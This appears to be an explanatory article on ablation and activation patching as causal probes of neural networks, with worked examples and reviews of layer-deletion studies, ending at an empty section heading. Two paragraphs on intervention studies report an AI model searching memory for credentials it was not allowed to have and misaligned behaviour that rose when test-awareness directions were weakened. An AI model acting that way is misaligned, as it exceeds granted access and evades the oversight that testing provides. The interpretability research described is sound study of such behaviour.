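# Ablation as a causal probe of neural networks: predicting and measuring what happens when an internal activation is set to zero

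## What ablation is and how its effects are measured

Ablation is a method for finding out what the parts of a trained neural network contribute to its output. A researcher runs the network on an input, runs it again on the same input while overwriting one internal quantity, often with zero, and compares the two runs. The method resembles lesion studies in neuroscience, which infer what a brain region does from what goes wrong without it. Ablation is much easier than a lesion study because it takes only a few lines of code and doesn't permanently change the network.

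### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a long calculation made of multiplications, additions and a few simple nonlinear functions. Its *weights* are set by training and stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are the intermediate numbers it computes from a particular input, so they differ from input to input. A *neuron*, the smallest unit, multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's single activation for that input. A common nonlinear function, ReLU, turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged.

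Today's language models are mostly *transformers*, networks that predict the next word of a text. Given "The Colosseum is in the city of", a good one ranks "Rome" first. The text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words; Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct needs four of them for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues point out in *PatchLens* (2026), which presents a browser tool for looking inside such models. Each token becomes a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and a stack of layers then adds to that vector step by step. The running sum at one position in the text is the *residual stream*. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, a study of a language model at Google DeepMind, write the step at layer $l$ and position $t$ as

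$$z_t^l = z_t^{l-1} + a_t^l + m_t^l ,$$

where $z$ is the residual stream, $a$ the output of an *attention layer* and $m$ the output of an *MLP layer* (short for multilayer perceptron). An attention layer consists of several *attention heads*. At each position, a head spreads a total share of one over that position and the earlier ones, then writes a correspondingly weighted mixture of what it finds there into the stream. Heads are the only route by which information travels between words, and it travels only forward, because the architecture blocks any view of later positions. An MLP layer works on each position separately, with a large bank of neurons that read the stream and write back to it.

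Before a layer or the output reads the stream, *normalization* rescales it to a standard size. In the model that McGrath and colleagues used, this means dividing by

$$\sigma(z) = \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_{i=1}^{d} z_i^2}$$

and multiplying each of the $d$ entries by a learned constant, its gain. If every entry of the stream doubled, the next reader would receive the same numbers as before. At the top of the stack, the output step multiplies the normalized stream by a final matrix of weights, the *unembedding matrix* $W_U$, and obtains one score for every word in the vocabulary. These scores are the *logits* $\pi$. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, $p_i = e^{\pi_i} / \sum_j e^{\pi_j}$, from which it follows that

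$$\pi_i - \pi_j = \ln (p_i / p_j).$$

The difference between two words' logits, the *logit difference*, determines the odds between them, regardless of the other logits. A single logit means little on its own, because adding the same constant to every logit changes no probability. McGrath and colleagues therefore subtract the mean logit over the vocabulary before comparing logits from two runs.

### Overwriting an activation

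These quantities form a causal graph, in which an arrow runs from each number to the numbers computed from it. An ablation intervenes in this graph by cutting the arrows into an activation $A$, setting $A$ to a chosen value $\tilde a$, and letting everything downstream compute as usual. The standard notation is the do-operator, popularized by Judea Pearl, in which $\pi(x \mid \mathrm{do}(A = \tilde a))$ denotes the logits on input $x$ when $A$ is set to $\tilde a$.

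Epidemiologists and economists have to argue about which causal links exist, whereas a neural network's causal graph is known completely, down to each weight. McGrath and colleagues observe that the difficulties are almost the reverse of the usual ones. Researchers can read every variable at once and intervene as often as they like, but there are enormous numbers of variables and most have no evident meaning.

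An ablation can target a single number, a neuron, a head, a whole layer, any of these at one position in the text, or a direction. If $v$ is a vector of length one, replacing the stream $z$ by $z - (z \cdot v)\,v$ removes whatever the stream contains along $v$ and leaves the rest unchanged. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026), which studies models that give up an answer under pressure, describes applying this projection at three points in every layer so that no part of the model can write to that direction. Software does the overwriting through a *hook*, a small function that runs when a layer finishes and can alter its output. The paper used the same code for the normal and ablated runs and installed the hooks only for the ablated one. This avoids the slight differences that can arise between two implementations of one model for reasons unrelated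 to the ablation.

Ablating an activation does not change the network's weights. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) describes the component as removed "for that specific run", and the next run is normal again. Setting a weight to zero, by contrast, affects every later input. Ablation can change the weights only if training continues with the activation held at zero. Training moves each weight in proportion to the derivative of the error with respect to that weight. For a weight that carries an activation $h$ to a later neuron with weighted sum $s$, this derivative is $(\partial E / \partial s)\, h$, which is zero when $h$ is held at zero. The weights that feed $h$ also stop updating, because the error no longer depends on them. The other weights can still change, and the network may eventually learn to do without $h$. An ordinary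 ablation experiment involves no training, so if a later layer behaves differently in the ablated run, its inputs have changed and its weights have not.

### The choice of replacement

Zero is the simplest replacement and the one most people picture. Its drawback is that zero has no special status inside a network: a neuron may sit near 5 on every ordinary input, and then 0 is an extreme value rather than a neutral one, which can do damage of its own. Three replacements are in common use, and McGrath and colleagues define them as follows, with $Z(u)$ the activation on input $u$:

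$$\text{zero: } \tilde z = 0 \qquad \text{mean: } \tilde z = \mathbb{E}_u[Z(u)] \qquad \text{resample: } \tilde z = Z(u') \text{ for a randomly drawn input } u'.$$

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes the average activation over 20,000 samples, separately for each position in the text. When it sets activations to zero, it skips the first position, whose activation is the same for every input and so carries no information about the input. It also tests replacing the activation with a constant that an optimizer tunes to change the output as little as possible.

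Mean and resample ablation can give different results. Suppose an activation is 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, and a later neuron outputs the amount by which it exceeds 6. Mean ablation replaces the activation with 5, so the later neuron outputs 0. Resample ablation replaces it with 0 or 10 with equal chance, so the later neuron outputs 0 or 4, which averages to 2 over many draws. The results differ because the later neuron is nonlinear, and mean ablation averages its input while resample ablation averages its output. No real input produces an activation of 5, so mean ablation can also be off-distribution, meaning that it creates a state unlike any that a real input would produce. Resampled values do occur naturally, which is why McGrath and colleagues call resample ablation probably the most principled method. Its results are noisy, so one has to average over many draws.

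Mean and resample ablation also remove less than zeroing does. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that they delete the information that varies across the chosen set of inputs and keep what is constant. If all the inputs are English sentences about landmarks, the replacement activation still carries the information that the text is in English and about a landmark, so the experiment measures only the loss of whatever distinguishes one landmark from another. This can be an advantage if the experimenter chose the inputs with it in mind.

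*Activation patching* goes further by choosing the second input deliberately. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of finding where a model handles the Colosseum by saving the activations on "The Louvre is in", inserting them one at a time into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and watching the logits for "Paris" and "Rome". Activations from the Italian sentence "Il Colosseo è dentro" would instead show where the model keeps track of the language. Lincroft and colleagues copied the layer-20 state at the word "Tower" from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a run on the Colosseum prompt, and the prediction changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

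Patching can run in either direction. Inserting activations from the altered prompt into the clean run shows which parts are necessary for the behaviour. Resample ablation does this, and zero and mean ablation do the same with zeros or average activations as the replacements. Inserting clean activations into the run on the altered prompt shows which parts are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Disturbing the head, the neuron or either word's vector in the clean run breaks the prediction, so all of them are necessary. If the altered prompt is two random words, restoring the neuron's activation alone brings "Prize" back, but restoring the head's output does not, because "Peace"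 is still missing.

### Why intervene at all

Reading activations without changing them takes less computation and can reveal a lot. The *logit lens*, for example, applies the model's final output step to the residual stream at an intermediate layer, which gives a provisional prediction. But later layers may overwrite a word that ranks first at layer 10, and information that later layers do use may never appear among the top words. Two activations can also rise and fall together because an earlier one affects both, in which case changing one does not change the other. Only an intervention can distinguish this from a case where one activation affects the other.

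Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Mythos Preview, documented in April 2026, include an example of effects that observing a feature would not have revealed. In one episode, the model had searched a computer's memory for credentials it was not supposed to have. The researchers examined a feature, a direction in the model's activations, that they had labelled "unsafe and risky code" and that belonged to a family associated with such actions. Amplifying the feature sharply reduced the searching, often because the model refused to continue. Weakening it also reduced the searching, but in this case the model went about the task by ordinary means.

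Researchers use ablation and related methods to find which parts of a model produce a behaviour and to test whether an internal signal that looks worrying affects what the model does. In its June 2026 documentation for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported weakening three directions associated with the model's recognition that it is being tested. It subtracted a small multiple of each direction from the residual stream instead of zeroing them. Weakening one direction made the model mention tests less often and increased its misaligned behaviour across 200 simulated scenarios, but control directions built from unrelated sentence pairs sometimes changed misaligned behaviour by a similar amount.

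### What to compare between the two runs

The most obvious way to measure an ablation's effect is to compare the network's outputs with and without it, but the result depends on the metric. Suppose only two words are in contention and an ablation reduces the leading word's logit difference by 2. The word's probability falls from 0.998 to 0.982 if its lead was 6, but from 0.73 to 0.27 if its lead was 1. If the leading word is the correct one, accuracy on this example stays at 1 in the first case and drops to 0 in the second, because accuracy measures only whether the correct word ranks first. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), a study of an image-recognition network, lists the metric among the choices that papers often leave implicit, along with the replacement value and the set of inputs that supplies it.

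The ablation also changes quantities in later layers, up to the output. The *change under ablation* of each quantity is its value in the ablated run minus its value in the clean run.

| Quantity | How to compute it | What a change would indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of a later activation | Average over the entries of a vector, or over many inputs | A general shift up or down |
| Spread | Standard deviation around that mean | Values that lie further apart or closer together |
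| Size | Square root of the sum of squared entries | A layer that writes more or less into the stream |
| Share of active neurons | Fraction with an activation above zero (for ReLU neurons) | Neurons that switch on or fall silent |
| Attention pattern | The shares that each head gives to the earlier positions | Heads that draw on other words than before |
| Each later layer's contribution to the logits | The layer's output, normalized and multiplied by $W_U$ | Layers that make up for the loss or add to it |
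| Output | Logits, logit difference, probability or accuracy | The overall consequence |

The shares in an attention pattern are usually called attention weights, but they are activations, because the network computes them anew for each input. They can therefore change even though the network's learned weights are fixed.

For a vector with $d$ entries, the squared size divided by $d$ equals the squared mean plus the squared spread, so any two of these statistics determine the magnitude of the third. Different vectors can match on all three. For example, $(3, 4)$ and $(4, 3)$ both have mean 3.5, spread 0.5 and size 5, yet a later layer may respond to them very differently. A careful comparison therefore also includes the size of the *difference* between the clean and the ablated vector, which is about 1.4 in this example. Changes in these statistics show that something downstream responded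 to the ablation, but not whether the response affected the prediction.

Almost any disturbance would produce some response, so measuring an ablation's effect requires a baseline. *Size-Matched Nulls* compares each ablation with other perturbations of equal size at the same place and attributes only the excess effect to the ablated part. For its control, the capitulation paper also ablated a direction that had failed an earlier validation test. If that had changed the model's behaviour, the procedure would have been disturbing the model in some generic way.

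### Total, direct and indirect effect

Say the quantity of interest, $Y$, is the logit for "Rome". Let $Z$ be the activation under study, with the value $z$ in the clean run and $\tilde z$ after ablation, and let $M$ stand for all the other activations, with clean values $m$ and values $\tilde m$ in the ablated run. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total effect} &= Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=\tilde z)) - Y \\
\text{direct effect} &= Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=\tilde z,\; M=m)) - Y \\
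\text{indirect effect} &= Y(\mathrm{do}(Z=z,\; M=\tilde m)) - Y .
\end{aligned}$$

A plain ablation measures the total effect, because it lets every later part of the network change in response. To measure the direct effect, one makes the same replacement but holds everything else at its clean value, so the change can reach the output only along the residual stream. To measure the indirect effect, one keeps $Z$ at its clean value and gives the later parts the values they would have taken under the ablation. Only an activation at the last position of the text can have a direct effect on the next word, because a change at any other position has to pass through an attention head to reach the last position.

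Measuring a direct effect this way appears to require a special run with thousands of activations held in place. The residual stream makes that unnecessary. Its final value is a plain sum: the vector it started with, plus the output of every layer. Write $G$ for the normalization's gains. If $\sigma$ stays fixed at its clean value, the logits are

$$\pi = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big( z^0 + \sum_{l} (a^l + m^l) \Big) G\, W_U ,$$

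in which each layer has its own separate term. Replace $a^l$ by $\tilde a^l$, leave all the other terms alone, and subtract:

$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{\tilde a^l - a^l}{\sigma}\, G\, W_U .$$

For zero ablation, $\tilde a^l$ is zero, so the direct effect is minus the layer's own output multiplied by the final matrix, and computing it doesn't require a second run. McGrath and colleagues report this value without the minus sign, as the layer's contribution in the clean run. A layer that directly raises the predicted word's logit therefore has a positive value in their results, and zeroing it has a negative direct effect of the same magnitude. The logit lens differs in applying the same matrix to the whole accumulated stream rather than to one layer's addition to it.

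If $\sigma$ stays fixed, the same sum splits the total effect exactly into the direct effect and the indirect effect, which is the sum of the changes in all later layers' contributions. Suppose an attention layer contributes +2.0 to the logit for "Rome" and a later MLP layer contributes −0.5. Zeroing the attention layer has a direct effect of −2.0. If the MLP layer then contributes only −0.1 because its input has changed, the indirect effect is +0.4 and the total effect is −1.6. In a real ablated run $\sigma$ does change, because removing a vector from the stream changes the stream's size, and this rescaling can by itself offset part of the drop in the logit.

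A small direct effect does not make a part unimportant. The head that copies "Nobel" in Heimersheim and Nanda's circuit need not raise the logit for "Prize" at all, and the prediction still fails without it. Its whole influence is indirect. That leads to a simple expectation, which McGrath and colleagues spell out. Removing a part that supports the right answer takes away its direct contribution, and it may also break later parts that relied on its output, so the damage should be at least as large as the direct effect. With the sign convention used here,

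$$\text{total effect} \;\le\; \text{direct effect} \;<\; 0 ,$$

or, with $\sigma$ fixed, the indirect effect should be zero or negative. The inequality assumes that a later part which loses some of its usual input contributes the same as before or less to the right answer, and never more.

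## A four-neuron network with one neuron set to zero

That assumption can fail in a network of four hidden neurons, which is small enough to compute by hand. The input is one number, $x$. Two first-layer neurons read $x$, two second-layer neurons read the first layer, and the output $y$ is the sum of the second layer:

$$\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(2x), & h_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(x),\\
u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2), & u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(2h_2 - h_1 - 0.5),\\
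y &= u_1 + u_2 .
\end{aligned}$$

### The forward pass

At $x = 1$ the first layer is $h = (2, 1)$, so $u_1 = 3$. The weighted sum inside $u_2$ is $2 - 2 - 0.5 = -0.5$, which ReLU turns into 0, so $u_2 = 0$ and $y = 3$.

When $h_1$ is held at 0 and the rest is computed as usual, $h_2$ is still 1, because it depends only on $x$, and $u_1$ falls to 1. The sum inside $u_2$ becomes $2 - 0 - 0.5 = 1.5$, so $u_2$ switches on, and $y = 2.5$. The output loses 2 through $u_1$ and gains 1.5 through $u_2$, a net change of only −0.5.

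The gain comes from the minus sign in the formula for $u_2$. In the clean run, $h_1$ keeps $u_2$ below its threshold, so $u_2$ contributes more when $h_1$ is set to zero. The inequality rules out such an increase. $u_2$ applies the same formula to a different input, and no part of the network detects a loss.

Lowering $h_1$ gradually shows where the compensation starts. With $h_2$ at 1,

$$y = 1 + h_1 + \max(0,\; 1.5 - h_1).$$

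As $h_1$ decreases from 2 to 1.5, the output falls by the same amount, from 3 to 2.5. Below 1.5, an equal increase in $u_2$ offsets any further decrease in $u_1$, so the output stays at 2.5. Halving $h_1$ therefore lowers the output by 0.5, as much as zeroing it does.

The gradient, the slope of the output with respect to an activation, overestimates the effect of setting $h_1$ to zero. At the clean run the slope of $y$ with respect to $h_1$ is 1, so by this estimate a change of −2 in $h_1$ should lower the output by 2, four times the true amount. The slope describes only very small changes in $h_1$, which do not turn $u_2$ on. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives a one-neuron example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 2)$. With both inputs at 0, its output and gradient are both 0, although the neuron turns on when the inputs sum to more than 2. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016)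 had already pointed out that a ReLU can carry information while it is off. Here, the zero at $u_2$ indicates that $h_1$ is large relative to $h_2$.

The slope in the ablated run is $1 - 1 = 0$, which would also give the wrong answer, implying that $h_1$ has no effect. Any method that estimates ablation effects from gradients has to deal with this problem.

### What the second layer's statistics show

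| Second layer | Clean run | $h_1$ zeroed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations $(u_1, u_2)$ | (3, 0) | (1, 1.5) | (−2, +1.5) |
| Mean | 1.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 |
| Standard deviation | 1.5 | 0.25 | −1.25 |
| Size | 3 | 1.80 | −1.20 |
| Share of active neurons | half | all | +half |
| Output $y$ | 3 | 2.5 | −0.5 |

The mean hardly changes, while the standard deviation drops to a sixth of its clean value. The difference between the two activation vectors, $(-2, 1.5)$, has size 2.5, nearly as large as the clean vector. Someone who recorded only the mean would wrongly conclude that the ablation barely affected the second layer.

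In this network the mean tracks $y$ only because $y$ is the sum of two neurons, and so always twice their mean. If the output were $u_1 - u_2$ instead, the first five rows of the table would stay the same, but the output would go from 3 to −0.5.

### A neuron that is off and a neuron that is irrelevant

Zeroing $u_2$ has no effect in the clean run, where it is already 0, but lowers the output from 2.5 to 1 after $h_1$ has been zeroed. We can add a third neuron to the second layer, $u_3 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-h_1 - h_2)$, which is off for every input. In the clean run, $u_2$ and $u_3$ are both 0, zeroing either has no effect, and the gradients of their incoming weights are all 0. They differ only when $h_1$ is zeroed, which turns $u_2$ on and leaves $u_3$ at 0.

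Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that this can happen even when both parts are active. Their construction has two candidates, $b$ and $n$, each with activation 1. The output contains the term

$$[\,q + (1-q)\,a_b\,]\,w ,$$

where $a_b$ is the activation of $b$, $w$ is a direction in the logits, and $q$ is 1 while some main part of the network is present and 0 once it has been removed. Nothing in the output depends on $n$. While $q = 1$, the bracket equals 1 whatever $a_b$ is, so $b$ has no gradient and no ablation effect, just like $n$. When $q$ drops to 0, $b$ supplies the whole of $w$ and the output doesn't change at all. Ablating $b$ as well then removes $w$, and ablating $n$ still does nothing.

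The same paper measured how much this matters in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. Earlier work had identified eight backup attention heads that take over when three main heads are removed. Gong and colleagues ranked 141 candidate heads by a gradient-based score and computed the probability that a randomly chosen backup head ranks above a randomly chosen other head, which is 0.5 for guessing. This probability was 0.650 with gradients from the clean run and 0.767 with gradients recomputed after removing the three main heads. Ranking by the *difference* between the two scores raised it to 0.911. This gain makes sense in the four-neuron network too, where $u_2$ stands out because its importance changes. However, these results come from one well-studied circuit in a small model, and recomputing the gradients requires already knowing which heads to remove.

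### The backward pass

Training would adjust the weights to reduce an error, and the ablation changes these adjustments as well. Suppose the target output is 4 and the error is $E = \tfrac12 (y-4)^2$. The derivative of the error with respect to the output is $y - 4$, which is −1 in the clean run and −1.5 in the ablated run. Multiplying the derivative at each receiving neuron by the activation that the weight carries gives these gradients:

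| Weight | Value | Gradient, clean run | Gradient, $h_1$ zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x \to h_1$ | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| $x \to h_2$ | 1 | −1 | −4.5 |
| $h_1 \to u_1$ | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| $h_2 \to u_1$ | 1 | −1 | −1.5 |
| $h_1 \to u_2$ | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| $h_2 \to u_2$ | 2 | 0 | −1.5 |
| $u_1 \to y$ | 1 | −3 | −1.5 |
| $u_2 \to y$ | 1 | 0 | −2.25 |

A negative gradient means that training would raise the weight.

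In the ablated run, every weight into or out of $h_1$ has a gradient of 0, as expected for an activation held at 0. The gradient of the weight $h_1 \to u_2$ was already 0 before the ablation because $u_2$ was off.

Most of the remaining gradients grow in magnitude. The gradient at $x \to h_2$ grows the most, from −1 to −4.5. The larger error accounts for 0.5 of this change, and the new route through $u_2$, which $h_2$ enters with a weight of 2, accounts for the other 3. The exception is $u_1 \to y$, whose gradient halves because the error grew by half while $u_1$ shrank to a third of its earlier value.

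Chizat, Marion and Yesbay (2025), in *Phase Diagram of Dropout for Two-Layer Neural Networks in the Mean-Field Regime*, give the same rule for dropout, a training technique that zeroes, or masks, random neurons at each step. Each neuron's update is multiplied by a factor that is 0 when the neuron is masked, and the other neurons' updates use the masked network's error.

With $h_1$ held at 0 and the constant −0.5 fixed, one gradient descent step on all the weights, with a step size of 0.05, raises the ablated network's output from 2.5 to 3.69. The step doesn't change the weights into or out of $h_1$. If $h_1$ then returns to its normal value of 2, the output is 3.61. Zeroing $h_1$ lowered the output by 0.5 before the step, but now raises it slightly.

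Something similar happens in a small transformer. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) trained two-layer networks without MLP layers to label an image by matching it to one of two labelled examples. With all eight heads in the second layer, the network reached 99.99% accuracy, and zeroing its strongest head after training still left about 98%. They then retrained the network eight times from the same starting weights, each time leaving a different one of these heads active and holding the other seven at zero. Each head alone learned the task almost perfectly, only somewhat later. Ablating a part during training therefore tests whether a network *can* learn to do without it, which says little about how much the finished network relies on it.

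The reverse operation leaves the activation as it is and blocks only the gradient. *Gradient Routing* (2024) uses it to control which parts of a network learn from which data. Blocking the gradient at $h_1$ would leave the output at 3 and the gradient of $h_1 \to u_1$ at −2, but the gradient of $x \to h_1$ would be 0.

### Zeroing weights instead

Setting weights to zero makes the removal of $h_1$ permanent. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) defines weight ablation as zeroing all the weights that produce an activation, its constant term, and all the weights that multiply it. In the example, these weights are $x \to h_1$, $h_1 \to u_1$ and $h_1 \to u_2$.

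At $x = 1$ the result is the same as before, $y = 2.5$. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (Khemais, 2026) proves more generally that, for a single part and a fixed input, projecting a direction out of the part's output weights gives every node of the network the same value as making the matching change to the part's activation. The part computes its activation before the edited weights are applied, so both changes write the same vector into the stream, and all later computation is identical. In five small trained transformers, the two methods differed by at most 0.000008 logits, which is rounding error. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) relates the two kinds of change more broadly, including weight updates from training, but only to first order, so the relation may not hold for large changes.

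Zeroing the neuron's weights gives the same output as zeroing its activation on any one input, but only the weight edit carries over to later runs. For any $x$ above 0.25, the clean network outputs $3x$ and the network with the neuron's weights zeroed outputs $3x - 0.5$, so at $x = 2$ they output 6 and 5.5. If only the activation had been zeroed, in a run at $x = 1$, the next run at $x = 2$ would output 6. A transformer uses the same weights at every position of a text, so zeroing a neuron's weights is equivalent to zeroing its activation at every position, not just one.

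The result also depends on which weights are zeroed. Zeroing only $h_1 \to u_1$ leaves $h_1$ at 2, so it still inhibits $u_2$. The output falls by 2, to 1, and this time the gradient's prediction is exactly right because $u_2$ does not make up for any of the loss. Zeroing both outgoing weights, $h_1 \to u_1$ and $h_1 \to u_2$, gives an output of 2.5 again.

Setting the neuron's activation to 0 gives the same output as setting its outgoing weights to 0, but the gradients differ. When the activation is 0, the gradients of both outgoing weights are 0. When the weights are 0 and the activation is still 2, each weight has a gradient of $-1.5 \times 2 = -3$, and further training would bring both connections back. *Rigging the Lottery* (2019) uses this property in a training method that regularly removes the connections with the smallest weights and restores the absent ones with the largest gradients.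 Each restored connection starts with a weight of zero, so it doesn't affect the output at first.

### Patching in another input's value

Activation patching would replace $h_1$ with its value on another input, and in the example the result depends heavily on which input that is. The value from $x = 2$ is 4, which raises the output at $x = 1$ from 3 to 5. The value from $x = 0.5$ is 1, which lowers the output from 3 to 2.5. The value from $x = 0$ is 0, so this patch is a zero ablation.

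Khemais gives a formula for the difference in an idealized network whose parts act independently. Suppose a score decides between two answers by its sign, and part $i$ adds $\beta_i \alpha_i(x)$ to the score on input $x$. For a receiving input $B$ and a second input $A$, the two interventions change the score on $B$ by

$$\text{patching: } \beta_i\,[\alpha_i(A) - \alpha_i(B)] \qquad\qquad \text{ablation: } -\beta_i\,\alpha_i(B).$$

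Ablating a part measures its contribution on one input, while patching measures how much its contribution differs between two inputs. The size of one effect doesn't limit the size of the other. If a part contributes the same amount on both inputs, patching it has no effect, however large its ablation effect is.

The opposite case needs only two parts. Each adds −½ to the score on $B$ and +1 on $A$, and nothing else contributes, so the score is −1 on $B$ and 2 on $A$. Patching either part from $A$ into $B$ moves the score on $B$ from −1 to +½ and flips the answer. Ablating either part on $B$ moves the score from −1 to −½, which leaves the answer unchanged. Neither part responds to the other, so this network has no compensation. A small ablation effect can therefore come from redundancy alone, without anything like $u_2$ switching on.

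Khemais found the same pattern in a small transformer trained to look up values by their keys. Each prompt listed key-value pairs and ended with a marker and a displayed symbol. The marker determined whether the symbol was the key or whether the network first had to undo a fixed scrambling to get the key. Patching the first layer's MLP output from one format into the other flipped the answer on 85% of prompt pairs. Removing the directions that carried the contrast between formats from that MLP's output weights left 57% of answers correct in the receiving format. In nearly all the other cases, the network gave the value paired with the displayed symbol, as if that symbol were the key. So the edit had removed the unscrambling and left the lookup intact.

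That was a single site in a network trained on an artificial task. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026), a companion paper, repeated the comparison on an independently pretrained model that wasn't chosen to suit the theory. It patched and zeroed the same sets of parts, and the two measures disagreed in most of the cases it examined.

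## Skipping whole layers

A residual stream makes it easy to ablate an entire layer by leaving out what the layer adds and passing the stream unchanged to the next layer. This is zero ablation of the layer's whole output. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) did this to image classifiers in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, the year before the first transformer.

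### Image networks

Their residual networks are stacks of modules, each of which adds its output to its input:

$$y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1}).$$

Deleting module $i$ leaves $y_i = y_{i-1}$. Veit and colleagues trained a residual network with 54 modules (110 layers) to sort small photographs into ten classes, then deleted one module at a time without retraining. They did the same to a 15-layer network of the older VGG type, in which each layer reads only the output of the layer before it. Deleting any VGG layer reduced performance to chance. In the residual network, deleting a module made a noticeable difference only for the few that lower the image's resolution, and even then the harm was modest. Deleting more modules at random raised the error smoothly, from about 6% for the full network to around 20% with 10 modules gone, and performance dropped severely with 20 gone.

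Their explanation starts from writing the recursion out. For two modules,

$$y_2 = y_0 + f_1(y_0) + f_2\big(y_0 + f_1(y_0)\big),$$

so the input can reach the output through neither module, through either one, or through both. That makes four paths, and $n$ modules make $2^n$. Deleting a module removes half of them, whereas VGG has a single path and any deletion breaks it. After $d$ deletions, the fraction of paths through exactly $x$ modules that survives is

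$$\binom{n-d}{x} \Big/ \binom{n}{x}.$$

With 10 of 54 modules deleted, 34% of the paths through 5 modules survive, as do 10% of those through 10 and less than 0.1% of those through 27, the most common length. Veit and colleagues also found that almost all of the gradient during training came from paths through 5 to 17 modules, which make up 0.45% of the total. If the network relies mainly on these short paths, a fair number of the paths that matter survive 10 deletions. After 20 deletions, 9% of the 5-module paths and 0.5% of the 10-module paths remain, which fits the severe drop in performance.

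Counting paths can't explain why some modules matter more than others, because every module lies on exactly half of the paths. The output is also not a sum of separate contributions from each path, because $f_2$ is nonlinear and its response to a sum of inputs is generally not the sum of its responses to each input.

### Deleting and swapping layers in language models

*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) repeated the deletion experiment on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial. Deleting any other layer barely raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text.

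In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) zero-ablated each layer in turn in four GPT-2 models and four models from Pythia, a family of open research models. In a separate experiment, they swapped each pair of neighbouring layers. On a million tokens of text, the altered models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. In the middle of the network, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting a layer, so the order of these layers matters less than their presence.

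Deleting the first layer ruined the models' predictions, spreading probability over many words instead of concentrating it on a single wrong one. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, the step that turns tokens into vectors. Without that layer, all the later layers receive inputs unlike those in training. Much of the damage may come from how the later layers respond to these inputs, so it is a poor measure of how much information the first layer contributes.

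Lad and colleagues suspect that GPT-2 tolerates deletions better than Pythia because it was trained with dropout, which probably encourages redundancy, and because each of its layers has fewer parameters. Their experiments don't separate these causes. Veit and colleagues had earlier tested a related idea on image networks by skipping random modules during training. This made the networks only slightly more resilient to deletion than normal training did, so residual networks evidently tolerate losing layers without being trained for it.

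### How far the change spreads

The experiments so far measured the output. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, also measured what happens in between. Let $h_l$ be the stream entering layer $l$ in the clean run, so that the layer contributes $c_l = h_{l+1} - h_l$, and let $\bar c_l$ be its contribution when an earlier layer $s$ is skipped. The effect of skipping $s$ on layer $l$ is the relative change

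$$\frac{\lVert c_l - \bar c_l \rVert}{\lVert c_l \rVert}.$$

If a later layer writes $(3, 4)$ in the clean run and $(3, 3)$ in the ablated run, the change has size 1, the clean contribution has size 5, and the score is 0.2. A layer that writes nothing in the ablated run scores 1, and so does a layer that writes exactly twice its clean contribution. So the score measures how much the later layer depends on the skipped one, but not whether its change compensates for the ablation or adds to the damage.

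For each pair of layers, Csordás and colleagues took the largest score over all positions and prompts, because a late layer might matter only rarely. In a variant, they skipped the layer only up to a chosen position in the text and measured the change only after it, which isolates information the layer computed for later words. Their main experiment used Llama 3.1 70B on ten grade-school math problems. They present the results as heat maps with a scale cut off at 1, so readers can compare regions of the network but can't get precise values for single layers.

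| What changes in Llama 3.1 70B | Skipping a layer in the first half | Skipping a layer in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Later layers' contributions, all positions | Large change | Small change |
| Later layers' contributions, later positions only | Large change | Almost none, apart from a few layers at the very top |
| Output probabilities, all positions | Large change | About as large |
| Output probabilities, later positions only | Clear change | Minimal change |

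Each score is a maximum, so the low values in the second half are strong evidence, because even the most affected position hardly changed. The high values in the first half are weaker evidence, since one position on one prompt is enough to produce them.

Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly refines the prediction for the current word, with each layer working largely independently of the others. If removing a late layer barely changes what the layers after it contribute, those layers compensate little for its loss, and its total effect should be close to its direct effect. Removing an early layer changes the later contributions a lot, but the direction of the change can't be determined from the score alone.

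Not every model divides into halves this way. In Qwen 3 32B, the early layers seem not to build on one another's results from earlier positions, and layers start to combine information across positions only around layer 40. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applied the same test to models of protein sequences. Skipping early layers usually changed the layers after them more than skipping late layers did, but in ESM3, skipping layers in the first half also produced relatively small changes.

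Late layers also add less relative to the size of the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, the size of a layer's contribution divided by the size of the stream drops sharply near the middle of the network and rises again only in the last few layers. Skipping a late layer therefore causes only a small initial disturbance, whatever the layer computes.

### Neighbouring layers that write against each other

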